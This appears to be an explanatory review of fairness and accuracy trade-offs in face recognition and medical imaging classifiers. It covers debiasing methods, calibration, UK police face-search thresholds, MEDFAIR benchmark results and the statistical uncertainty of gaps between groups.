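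Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, object to this practice, which they say most papers on the subject still follow. Their own results show that it can be misleading. They tested networks on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), which contains 24,000 photo pairs from four ethnic groups. Replacing a 50-layer network with a 100-layer one raised average accuracy from 95.4% to 96.0% and reduced the standard deviation between groups from 0.93 to 0.67 points, so the larger network was fairer by that measure. At a single threshold, however, inequality between the groups rose from 0.64 to 0.88 for false matches and from 0.135 to 0.157 for missed matches.

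These inequality figures are Gini coefficients. For D groups, the coefficient for false matches is

[D / (D − 1)] × [sum over all i and j of |FMR(i) − FMR(j)|] / [2D² × average FMR].

It is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when one group has all the false matches. Because it is relative, it can rise even when every group's false match rate falls. In the first invented example, raising the shared threshold from 0.40 to 0.45 increases it from 0.64 to 0.71, even though both groups get far fewer false matches.

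Measuring accuracy with a separate threshold for each group can also hide an improvement. Linghu and colleagues tested ScoreNorm, which adjusts scores according to the person's group. With the 50-layer network and one threshold for everyone, it raised the true match rate from 74.1% to 75.3% and reduced both kinds of inequality. With separate thresholds, average accuracy and its spread between groups didn't change, probably because those thresholds already cancel any shift in a group's scores.

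### Training against lookalikes

The method that Linghu and colleagues propose, DeSCon, changes the training so that one threshold works better for every group. It starts from ArcFace, a relative of CosFace that adds the margin to the angle instead of the cosine. DeSCon adds a second loss that compares photos directly with each other, as a deployed system does. For a photo a, this loss is the average, over other photos p of the same person, of

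−ln [ e^(s cos(a, p)) / sum over x of e^(s cos(a, x)) ].

In the DeSCon-Hard version, the sum covers that person's other photos and the 10 most similar photos of strangers from the same ethnic group. The scale s is 64, so a stranger's photo with a cosine of 0.5 counts about 600 times as much as one with a cosine of 0.4. Training therefore concentrates on the lookalikes who would cause false matches at a strict threshold. The developer needs ethnic labels only during training.

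The table compares ArcFace with DeSCon-Hard. Each test applies one threshold to everyone.

| Test set and network | True match rate | Gini, false matches | Gini, missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFW, 50 layers | 74.1% → 74.7% | 0.637 → 0.577 | 0.135 → 0.119 |
| RFW, 100 layers | 75.4% → 75.8% | 0.879 → 0.637 | 0.157 → 0.133 |
| BFW, 50 layers | 76.6% → 77.4% | 0.440 → 0.418 | 0.198 → 0.178 |
| BFW, 100 layers | 78.0% → 79.9% | 0.641 → 0.344 | 0.216 → 0.194 |
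| VGGFace2, 50 layers | 87.0% → 87.2% | 0.789 → 0.767 | 0.133 → 0.123 |
| VGGFace2, 100 layers | 87.9% → 88.0% | 0.865 → 0.798 | 0.144 → 0.138 |

Every figure improved, so there was no trade-off between the true match rate and parity. But the false-match coefficients, though reported to three decimal places, are much less certain than that. On RFW, they move in steps of about 0.06, as the formula would give if the four groups had only 11 false matches in total. Splitting those 11 into 9, 2, 0 and 0 gives a coefficient of 0.879, while 7, 2, 2 and 0 gives 0.636. The large improvement for the 100-layer network could therefore come from two false matches moving to a different group. The same arithmetic suggests about 27 false matches across the eight groups in BFW, a collection balanced by sex and ethnicity. On VGGFace2, where Linghu and colleagues compared all the photos with one another, the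 improvements were smaller.

They also left out the error rates for individual groups, on the grounds that the Gini coefficients already summarise the disparity. Readers therefore can't tell which groups gained or whether any did worse.

Good results on a small fairness test may also not carry over to a stricter one. Using a 50-layer network, an earlier method, MixFairFace, had the highest true match rate on RFW, at 77.2%. On the larger IJB-C collection, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, its true match rate was 73.4%, compared with 90.9% for ArcFace and 91.4% for DeSCon-Hard.

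### Correcting scores after training

Some methods leave the network unchanged and convert its similarity scores into probabilities. Applying the same increasing function to every score can't change the gap in error rates between groups, because any threshold on the new scale accepts the same pairs as some threshold on the old one. To change the gap, the correction has to depend on something besides the score.

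Salvador, Cairns and colleagues published FairCal in 2022. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, describe it as sorting face templates into clusters and fitting a separate curve for each cluster to convert scores to probabilities. The clusters stand in for demographic groups, so the system doesn't need data on anyone's race or sex. The results depend on the number of clusters, and a small change in a template can move a face into another cluster with a different curve.

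Brown and Russell replace the clusters with a correction that varies smoothly. Let s be the cosine between the two templates and m their midpoint. The linear version of adaptive calibration estimates the probability of a match as

p = σ(w · m + v·s + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability, and w, v and b come from pairs whose correct answers are known. Suppose two pairs both have a cosine of 0.4, and the terms v·s and b cancel out. If w · m is −1 for the first pair and 1 for the second, their match probabilities are 27% and 73%. The density version also measures how far the midpoint is from its 20 nearest neighbours in the calibration data, because scores may mean something different where faces are sparse.

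Neither version uses group labels, even when fitting the correction. Both still need calibration pairs that represent the people the system will serve.

The next table gives results on RFW for two existing networks. The true match rate is measured at an overall false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Correction | Needs the person's group in use? | True match rate, ArcFace / MagFace | Worst-group AUC, ArcFace / MagFace |
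|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 61.7% / 49.6% | 0.963 / 0.941 |
| Separate threshold per group | Yes | 63.9% / 52.1% | 0.963 / 0.941 |
| FairCal | No | 65.9% / 52.2% | 0.967 / 0.945 |
| Adaptive, linear | No | 63.7% / 50.4% | 0.970 / 0.948 |
| Adaptive, density | No | 64.9% / 46.6% | 0.974 / 0.959 |

Separate thresholds leave each group's AUC unchanged because they don't reorder pairs within a group. The other corrections can reorder pairs, so they can improve recognition as well as calibration. FairCal had the highest true match rate with both networks, while the density version raised the worst-served group's AUC the most.

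The MagFace results show why a developer needs both measures. The density version raised AUC for the worst-served group, Asian faces, from 0.942 to 0.960 without lowering any other group's AUC. But the overall true match rate at the strict threshold fell by 3 percentage points. The two measures can move in opposite directions because AUC covers all thresholds, including many that no border agency would use.

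Brown and Russell emphasise the worst-served group's result over the gap between groups because levelling down can narrow the gap. (Russell also co-wrote Mittelstadt and colleagues' critique of levelling down.) They count how many groups improve, starting with the worst-served. The linear version raised AUC for every group in five of nine combinations of network and test set, and FairCal did so in three.

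The benefit may be much smaller for a system that already works well. In another test of the 100-layer ArcFace on RFW, which started from a higher baseline, the density version raised worst-group AUC only from 0.9903 to 0.9911. Since AUC can't exceed 1, the gap between groups was already below 0.01. On another collection, LFW, the linear version raised ArcFace's accuracy from 81.7% to 84.7% with the original templates. When Brown and Russell prepared the photos properly and made new templates, accuracy was 98.8% with or without the correction. Some of the gains in the main results may therefore come from compensating for poor templates.

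The main tests also used separate pairs for calibration and testing, but the same people could appear in both sets. A correction could therefore partly fit those individuals, as the larger margin for women did on CelebA.

### When a weak model looks fair

A small gap between groups can mean that a system barely recognises anyone, as with the CelebA network that the strongest penalty ruined. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine small open models that accept images and text. They showed each model two faces and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the faces were to belong to the same person. They excluded one model because it gave only two distinct ratings.

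The table shows RFW results for four of the other models. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Random guessing has an equal error rate of 50%.

| Model | Equal error rate | Gini, false matches |
|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B, adapted for faces | 29.5% | 0.293 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.4% | 0.176 |
| Ovis1.5 | 49.2% | 0.020 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 50.4% | 0.080 |

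Ovis1.5 had the smallest ethnic disparity, but it barely distinguished matching pairs from pairs of strangers. The reported difference and ratio between its groups imply that, at the chosen threshold, it accepted roughly three quarters of stranger pairs as matches in every group. FaceLLM-8B was the most accurate model, but the same calculation gives it false match rates from about 13% in one group to 61% in another. These error rates would make both models unusable at a border.

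Accuracy and parity don't have to conflict. On IJB-C, where each person has many more photos, FaceLLM-8B had the lowest equal error rate, 5.1%, and a Gini coefficient between the sexes of only 0.004. A developer can first reject models that are too inaccurate for the job, then compare the gaps between groups for the remaining models.

The Gini coefficients from this study aren't directly comparable with those for DeSCon. Linghu and colleagues multiply by D / (D − 1), where D is the number of groups, and Öztürk and colleagues don't. With four groups, this makes Linghu and colleagues' coefficient a third higher for the same error rates. The studies also use very different thresholds.

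### Do more accurate algorithms have smaller gaps?

NIST's large tests of commercial algorithms suggest that accuracy and group parity often go together. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, NIST's 2019 report found "undetectable" differences in false positives between groups for the most accurate search algorithms. Many less accurate ones produced more false positives for African and East Asian people than for Eastern Europeans.

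NIST now updates its demographic results as companies submit new algorithms. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* describes clear gains between the versions Cognitec submitted in 2018 and 2024. It focuses on false matches for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors. Cognitec's gains may not extend to other algorithms. The larger ArcFace network that Linghu and colleagues tested had a higher true match rate but more unequal errors.

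Two tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory allow a more direct comparison because they used the same photos. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated an older Cognitec algorithm that police use to search for suspects, and *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) evaluated its intended replacement. In both, the laboratory searched for photos of 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 police custody images, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't.

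A search is more demanding than verification because it compares each photo with 180,000 others, any of which could be a false match. If each comparison independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, about 16% of searches would return at least one.

Over a range of thresholds, the Idemia algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned no false positives for any group. The Cognitec algorithm had no such range. When the laboratory lowered Idemia's threshold until 5% of searches produced a false positive, the only significant differences were between age groups, with rates of 8.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 2.8% for those over 41. Cognitec had large differences between ethnic groups even when its overall false positive rate was 2.7%.

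Idemia's algorithm missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men when the threshold was so high that it missed 5% of people overall. A more accurate algorithm lets the operator choose a threshold where such group differences are very small. Perfect results for 401 people with mostly good photos don't guarantee perfect results on blurred CCTV images.

### Raising and lowering a police threshold

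British police use the Cognitec algorithm to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The laboratory's results depend heavily on the match threshold. In the table, a missed match means that the right person was not among the top two candidates who scored above the threshold.

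| Threshold | Searches with a false positive, White / Asian / Black | Black women only | Missed matches, White / Asian / Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.6% / 43.7% / 51.0% | 71.6% | 0.3% / 0.0% / 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% / 18.6% / 23.7% | 38.5% | 0.9% / 0.0% / 0.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.04% / 4.0% / 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.3% / 0.6% / 0.8% |
| 0.85 | 0.0% / 0.2% / 0.6% | 1.2% | 3.1% / 0.8% / 3.2% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% / 2.1% / 13.1% |

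Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes the gap in false positives but widens the largest ethnic gap in missed matches from 0.7 to 11 percentage points. The two kinds of error affect different groups. At 0.80, Black women have a false positive rate of 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90, Black men have the highest rate of missed matches, 17.0%. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise on these photos because it finds 97.4% of people overall and the remaining differences in false positives are not statistically significant.

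The two errors also harm different people. The laboratory points out that a false positive affects someone in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the search photo. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved. Raising the threshold therefore protects people in every group from false suspicion but hinders some investigations.

#### The reversed decision

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, uses internal documents to trace police chiefs' response to these findings. The chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold. They reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that searches were producing fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

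Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, confirmed the return to the original threshold in a statement quoted by DESIblitz. She said police chiefs had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public.

Potential matches can be right or wrong, so the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of people found only from 99.0% to 91.9%. The much larger fall in practice could mean that many of the lost matches were false. It could also mean that CCTV images score lower than the test photos, so a high threshold rejects more correct matches. To tell these explanations apart, the police would have to check how many potential matches were right at each threshold.

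According to Wilding and Boffey, the Home Office and police chiefs refused to say which threshold is in use. The Home Office says the operational setting finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's figures. The investigation's statement that false positives are almost 100 times as common for Black women as for White women matches the rates at 0.80, which are 9.9% and 0.1%. At 0.75 the ratio is only 12, but the difference between the two rates grows from about 10 to 35 percentage points. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so the same threshold would probably return false positives more often.

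The laboratory notes that the choice of search photos can affect who comes under suspicion more than the algorithm's bias does. When it weighted the searches to match arrest numbers, with a threshold of 0.70, Black women's share of the top false candidates fell from 37% to 9%. They were still heavily overrepresented, because they made up about 1% of those arrests.

#### Human checks

The Home Office relies on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes. A trained operator and an investigator must both review a potential match and treat it as intelligence that needs corroboration. Wilding and Boffey found that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to mistaken face matches by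 March 2026.

Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The data protection regulator did not hear about it until more than a year later, and a deputy commissioner complained about this in the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office then asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

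In November 2026, the inspectorate reported that some investigators didn't know that a match was not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some also acted without making enough further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the results. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings weaken the argument that human review makes a lower threshold safe.

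Earlier that month, the government had announced new legislation and an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

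## Selecting a model and checking that a trade-off is not noise

The British police chiefs were choosing a threshold for one finished algorithm. Developers make a similar choice earlier, because training usually produces several classifiers and they have to keep one. Different learning rates, penalty weights and stopping points can give dozens of versions. Two research teams could train the same versions and still report different trade-offs, because they chose by different rules or because chance affected the results on a small test set.

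### Three rules and four models

Suppose a developer has trained four models and measured them on validation images. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Overall AUC | Group A | Group B | Gap | Distance to the ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.091 |

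The simplest rule is to choose the model with the best overall AUC, which is Model 1. This rule tends to favour the larger group, because that group supplies most of the images.

Minimax Pareto selection starts from the Pareto front for the two groups' AUCs, which excludes Model 4 because Model 3 is better for both groups. From the models on the front, the developer picks the one with the highest worst-group AUC, which is Model 3. Restricting the choice to the front only matters for breaking ties, since a model that is at least as good as another for every group can't have a lower worst-group AUC.

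The third rule minimises the distance to an ideal point, often called DTO. The ideal point combines the best AUC any model reached for each group, here 0.92 for A and 0.83 for B. Model 2 is closest, at √(0.02² + 0.01²) = 0.022. A developer who looked only at the AUC gap between groups would choose Model 4, even though Model 3 has a higher AUC for both groups.

Suppose all four models came from standard training with different learning rates. Choosing the baseline by overall AUC and the "fair" classifier by worst-group AUC would mean comparing Model 1 with Model 3. Group B would appear to gain 0.05 and Group A to lose 0.07, although no fairness method was involved. Using the same rule for both would select the same model twice, so the trade-off would disappear.

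The DTO rule also has a weakness, because the ideal point depends on which models are in the set. If the developer adds a fifth model with AUCs of 0.98 for A and 0.70 for B, the ideal point moves to 0.98 and 0.83. Model 1 is then closer to it than Model 2 (distances of 0.078 and 0.081), so adding a model that nobody would use changes the choice between Models 1 and 2.

Any selection rule also favors models that scored well by chance. If 20 equally good models had independent errors of about 0.05 in their measured worst-group AUC, the top scorer would look about 0.09 better than it was. Testing the models on the same images makes these measurement errors similar, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

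Earlier papers selected models by many different rules. Of the 17 that Zong and colleagues surveyed, five didn't state their rule. Three used the validation result for the worst-served group, five used some other validation measure, and three reported a curve of accuracy against fairness. One reported the best test result for each measure separately, so its accuracy and its gap between groups could come from different models.

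### MEDFAIR

For MEDFAIR, Zong and colleagues tested both the selection rules and the fairness methods. They trained over 7,000 models on ten collections of medical images, including chest X-rays, skin photos, retinal photos, CT scans and brain MRI. The largest collection has 370,955 images and several have only a few hundred. The comparison covers eleven algorithms: standard training, resampling, separate output layers for each group, three adversarial methods, two that separate disease features from group features, GroupDRO, and two general methods for making networks more robust, SAM and SWAD. For each combination of algorithm, collection and attribute, Zong and colleagues searched 20 settings. They then averaged the results of three runs with different random seeds. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the images.)

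To compare algorithms across collections, they used ranks. On each of 18 combinations of collection and attribute, the best algorithm gets rank 1, the next rank 2 and so on. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. If they do, the Nemenyi test treats two algorithms as different when their average ranks are further apart than

q × √( k(k + 1) / 6N ),

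where k is the number of algorithms, N is the number of combinations and q comes from a standard table.

#### The effect of the selection rule

Zong and colleagues first applied the three rules to standard training alone. For worst-group AUC, minimax Pareto selection had an average rank of 1.49, where lower is better, and selection by overall AUC had 2.53. With three rules and 18 combinations, a difference of 0.78 is significant, so this gap of 1.04 is too. For overall AUC, minimax Pareto selection ranked worse by 0.73, just short of significance. Zong and colleagues conclude that helping the worst-served group this way need not reduce overall AUC much, but a result so close to the threshold is weak evidence that overall AUC does not fall at all.

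Minimax Pareto selection had modest effects. Averaged over the 18 combinations, it raised worst-group AUC by about 0.01 and lowered overall AUC by 0.005 to 0.007, depending on which of two conflicting entries for the retinal collection Papila is right. On the two large chest X-ray collections, worst-group AUC rose by only 0.003 and overall AUC fell by 0.006. On small collections, the rule can also lower worst-group AUC. On 384 eye scans, it reduced worst-group test AUC from 0.983 to 0.914, presumably because the validation set was too small to identify the best model.

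#### The effect of the fairness methods

Zong and colleagues then compared all eleven algorithms, using minimax Pareto selection throughout. No method significantly beat standard training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the gap. SWAD came closest. It averages the network's parameters over many training steps and uses no group information. The table compares its results with those of standard training.

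| Images and groups | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | Gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, sex | 0.881 → 0.888 | 0.881 → 0.887 | 0.000 → 0.001 |
| CheXpert, age | 0.881 → 0.888 | 0.784 → 0.845 | 0.103 → 0.048 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.863 → 0.871 | 0.855 → 0.864 | 0.009 → 0.009 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age | 0.864 → 0.871 | 0.811 → 0.822 | 0.053 → 0.051 |
| HAM10000, sex | 0.852 → 0.914 | 0.831 → 0.911 | 0.033 → 0.004 |
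| HAM10000, age | 0.900 → 0.896 | 0.775 → 0.867 | 0.147 → 0.057 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k, skin type | 0.915 → 0.933 | 0.907 → 0.909 | 0.037 → 0.068 |
| Papila, age | 0.650 → 0.823 | 0.532 → 0.664 | 0.249 → 0.336 |
| Brain MRI, age | 0.912 → 0.860 | 0.924 → 0.819 | 0.010 → 0.073 |

With standard training, the AUC gaps on the chest X-ray datasets were close to zero for sex and race and much larger for age. Many published trade-offs for sex on these datasets therefore concern a gap that was already very small.

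The finding of "no significant improvement" leaves open the possibility that some of the methods help. With eleven algorithms and 18 combinations, average ranks must differ by about 3.6 to be significant. Standard training's average rank for worst-group AUC was 5.1, so a rival would have needed an average of about 1.5, coming first or second almost every time. SWAD averaged 2.8 and beat standard training's worst-group AUC in 14 of the 18 combinations. If SWAD had been the only alternative, that result would have been significant in a simple sign test (p ≈ 0.03). But this p-value overstates the evidence, because SWAD was the best of ten alternatives and the combinations aren't independent, since several use the same images. SWAD is therefore promising, and none of the methods designed for fairness stands out.

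Some rows may also be misleading. On Papila, five of the ten alternatives have an AUC of exactly 1 for one age group, which is easy to reach by luck because there are so few glaucoma photos from younger patients. On MIMIC-CXR by age, the worst-group AUC for resampling is 0.710, which is 0.10 lower than for standard training, although their overall AUCs differ by less than 0.01. The runs may have used different age bands, in which case the ranks for those rows mean little.

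MEDFAIR's results also show why researchers should train their own baselines. Masroor and colleagues compared FairDi with standard-training results that match MEDFAIR's to three decimal places on HAM10000, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, so they probably copied those results from MEDFAIR. That would explain why they give conflicting baselines for HAM10000. Part of FairDi's apparent advantage may come from differences in how the two teams trained their networks.

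### Later benchmarks

Newer benchmarks mostly support MEDFAIR's findings. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 17 medical datasets and 20 foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. For classification, it compares three fairness methods on MIMIC-CXR, HAM10000 and a set of eye scans. The next table gives average AUCs for models adapted with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters.

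| Training | Women | Men | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 0.833 | 0.813 | 0.020 |
| With resampling | 0.843 | 0.825 | 0.019 |
| With GroupDRO | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.012 |
| With an adversary | 0.801 | 0.807 | 0.006 |

The adversary and GroupDRO narrowed the gap by lowering AUC for both sexes. Resampling helped both sexes and barely changed the gap. How the developer adapted the model mattered more than any of these methods. Training only a new last layer gave AUCs of 0.755 for women and 0.760 for men, with a mean gap of 0.005. Compared with that, LoRA widened the gap but made the classifier much better for both sexes.

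*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared standard training with 13 alternatives on four collections of photos of people, two of skin photos and one of birds. Every method was tuned separately for each collection, which took over 10,000 hours on graphics processors. Most of the fairness methods still didn't reliably beat well-tuned standard training. The choice of optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the learning rate and the starting parameters affected both accuracy and the gap. Using the same settings for every method can therefore make a method look better or worse than it is.

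Tan and colleagues chose the standard classifier by DTO. For each alternative, they first looked for models that improved results for both groups on the validation images, and chose the one with the smallest gap between groups. If there were none, they looked for models that helped the worse-served group at the other's expense, and then for models that harmed both groups. Using a different rule for the standard classifier favours the alternatives when gaps are compared, which makes the good results from standard training more convincing.

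They also checked whether each verdict from the validation images held on the test images. For RandAugment, the set of random image changes that also did well in Zietlow and colleagues' face experiments, it held on all seven collections. For the other 12 methods, it held only about half the time. One of these, DFR, which retrains the network's last layer, appeared to help both groups on all seven collections in validation but on only two in testing. A claim that a method helps everyone is therefore weak if it rests on the images used to select the model.

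In Tan and colleagues' results, RandAugment usually improved performance for the worse-served group but slightly widened the gap between groups. Overall performance rose on all seven collections, and worst-group performance rose on six and was unchanged on the seventh, but the gap in accuracy or AUC widened on five. Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment and say it consistently improves parity, which is a broader claim than their table supports.

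On HAM10000, GapReg, which penalizes the gap between groups, raised the equalized-odds score from 86.8 to 98.2 out of 100, but overall AUC fell from 0.884 to 0.850 and worst-group AUC from 0.847 to 0.826.

*OxEnsemble* (2025), which combines several networks, may be an exception to MEDFAIR's finding. It outperformed every baseline in its own tests on HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick-17k, and the result held with two types of network. But two skin-image datasets are too few to show that a method works on medical images in general, and no independent benchmark has yet overturned MEDFAIR's conclusion.

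### Could the gap be chance?

In the CheXpert experiment by Cherepanova and colleagues, standard training had a test AUC for consolidation of 0.896 for men and 0.808 for women. A gap of 0.088 looks large, but the test set has only 234 images. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error of an AUC, A, from the number of positive images, n₁, and negative images, n₀:

SE² = [ A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²) ] / (n₁n₀)

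Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

Q₁ estimates the chance that two random positives both outscore one negative, and Q₂ the chance that one positive outscores two negatives.

Cherepanova and colleagues say that 55% of the images show men, which means about 129 men and 105 women. They don't say how many of each have consolidation. Suppose 18 men and 15 women do. The standard error is then 0.050 for men and 0.070 for women. Because the two groups contain different people, the standard error of the gap is

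√(0.050² + 0.070²) ≈ 0.087.

The 95% interval runs from 0.088 − 1.96 × 0.087 to 0.088 + 1.96 × 0.087, or from −0.08 to 0.26, so men might be far ahead or women might be ahead. The counts of ill people affect the interval's width most, because the last term in the formula is much larger than the others and is roughly proportional to 1/n₁.

Since the counts are an assumption, it is worth trying others.

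| Positive men / women | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 / 15 | 0.087 | −0.08 to 0.26 |
| 24 / 9 | 0.100 | −0.11 to 0.28 |
| 36 / 30 | 0.063 | −0.04 to 0.21 |
| 89 / 65 | 0.049 | −0.01 to 0.18 |

The last row is close to the most favourable split possible, and its interval still includes zero. The number of positive cases changes the width of the interval, but with 129 men and 105 women, no number would make this gap significant by the formula.

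The true uncertainty is slightly larger, because the formula treats every image as independent, but the 234 images come from 200 patients, according to a datasheet for the collection, *Structured dataset documentation* (2021). The datasheet labels these images the validation set and lists a separate test set of 668 images from 500 patients. If the shares of men and of ill people were similar in the test set, its standard error would be about 0.05, so a gap of 0.088 would still not be significant.

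Women were ahead by 0.006 on the roughly 44,700 images that Cherepanova and colleagues held out for validation, which give a much more precise estimate. Software produced the labels for those images, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the validation result gives little reason to believe in a gap of 0.088.

The equal-loss penalty appeared to narrow this gap by 0.072, but that change is just as uncertain. Both classifiers were tested on the same 234 images, so their errors are related and the estimated change is more precise than it would be if each gap had been measured on different images. Even if the correlation between the two estimated gaps were 0.8, though, the standard error of the change would be nearly 0.06.

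### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Studies with several groups often report the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. The reported gap overstates the true one on average, because the groups measured as best and worst tend to be there partly by chance. Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate for every group, so the true gap is zero. The table shows the average gap a study would find between the highest and lowest group accuracy.

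| People tested per group | 2 groups | 6 groups | 24 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.022 |

In a study of 24 combinations of sex, race and age with 50 people in each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 22 points between the best and worst groups. Chance also makes measured worst-group performance too low on average. A method can therefore seem to help the worst-scoring group only because that group was unlucky in the first test and not in the second.

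Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that six common summaries of group differences all have this upward bias. For the variance between groups, the size of the bias is known exactly:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

With 50 people per group and 80% accuracy, the squared standard error of each group's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. If the true accuracy is the same for every group, the measured variance between groups will average 0.0032, and subtracting that amount removes the bias.

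The bootstrap alone doesn't solve the problem, because the measured group rates already contain chance variation and resampling the test data adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 equal groups with identical true performance. In 1,000 repetitions, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, while intervals that corrected for both sources of chance variation contained it 99.7% of the time. When the groups truly differed, the ordinary intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time and the corrected ones 95%.

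Lum and colleagues also tested a classifier that predicts income from census records. Ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero for both.

Their correction applies to the variance, not to the difference between the best and worst groups. For that difference, a practical remedy is to identify the best-served and worst-served groups on the validation set, then measure the gap between those same two groups on the test set. If the gap is negative, that is evidence that the ordering on the validation set was due to chance.

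### What seeds, splits and the bootstrap can settle

Repeating training with new seeds shows how much the result depends on random choices in training. It doesn't measure how much the result depends on the choice of test images, because every run uses the same ones. A few runs also give only a rough estimate of the spread between seeds. With three seeds, as in MEDFAIR, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.5 to 6 times the measured one. With five, it could still be from 0.6 to 2.9 times.

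Splitting the data by patient, so that no patient is in two sets, removes a source of error but doesn't measure uncertainty. MEDFAIR lists the number of patients in HAM10000 as unknown, so some patients may have photos in both its training and test sets. Repeating the whole experiment with different patient-level splits measures how much the result depends on which patients were in the training set.

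A bootstrap interval shows how much the result depends on who was in the test set. The resampling should draw patients, not images, and when comparing two classifiers, it should keep each patient's results from both together. The interval doesn't include variation from retraining unless the bootstrap also resamples the trained classifiers, as Zhang and colleagues did for chest X-rays. None of these checks shows whether the result would hold at another hospital.

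### What a paper should report

To let readers check a trade-off, a paper should give at least:

1. The number of patients and images in each group, with positive and negative cases counted separately, for the training, validation and test sets.
2. The rule for choosing a model, the images it used and the number of settings tried. The rule and the number of settings should be the same for standard training and for the fairness method.
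3. Each group's AUC, true positive rate, false positive rate and calibration on the test set, before and after the change, with the threshold and how the developer set it.
4. Results for standard training, balanced ERM and good data augmentation, all trained by the same team with the same network.
5. A 95% interval for the change in each group's result and for the change in the gap, based on resampling patients, along with the number of seeds and the spread between them.
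6. Every group, attribute and method that the team tested, including those that showed nothing.

A plot of each group's validation result for all the trained models would also let readers apply a different selection rule. Where privacy rules allow, the most useful addition is a file with each test patient's true label, group, and score from each classifier. Anyone can then recalculate the gaps and their intervals without training a network.

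## Testing the chosen model at other hospitals

Scanners, patients and disease rates may differ between hospitals, so test images from the training hospital can't show how a classifier will perform elsewhere. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on five other chest X-ray collections.

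| Collection | Location | Images | "No finding" | Enlarged heart | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, US | 357,167 | 39.8% | 14.9% | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford, US | 222,792 | 10.0% | 12.1% | Yes |
| NIH | Bethesda, US | 112,120 | 53.8% | 2.5% | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda, US | 11,582 | – | – | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | 34.9% | 9.5% | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | 41.2% | 22.6% | No |

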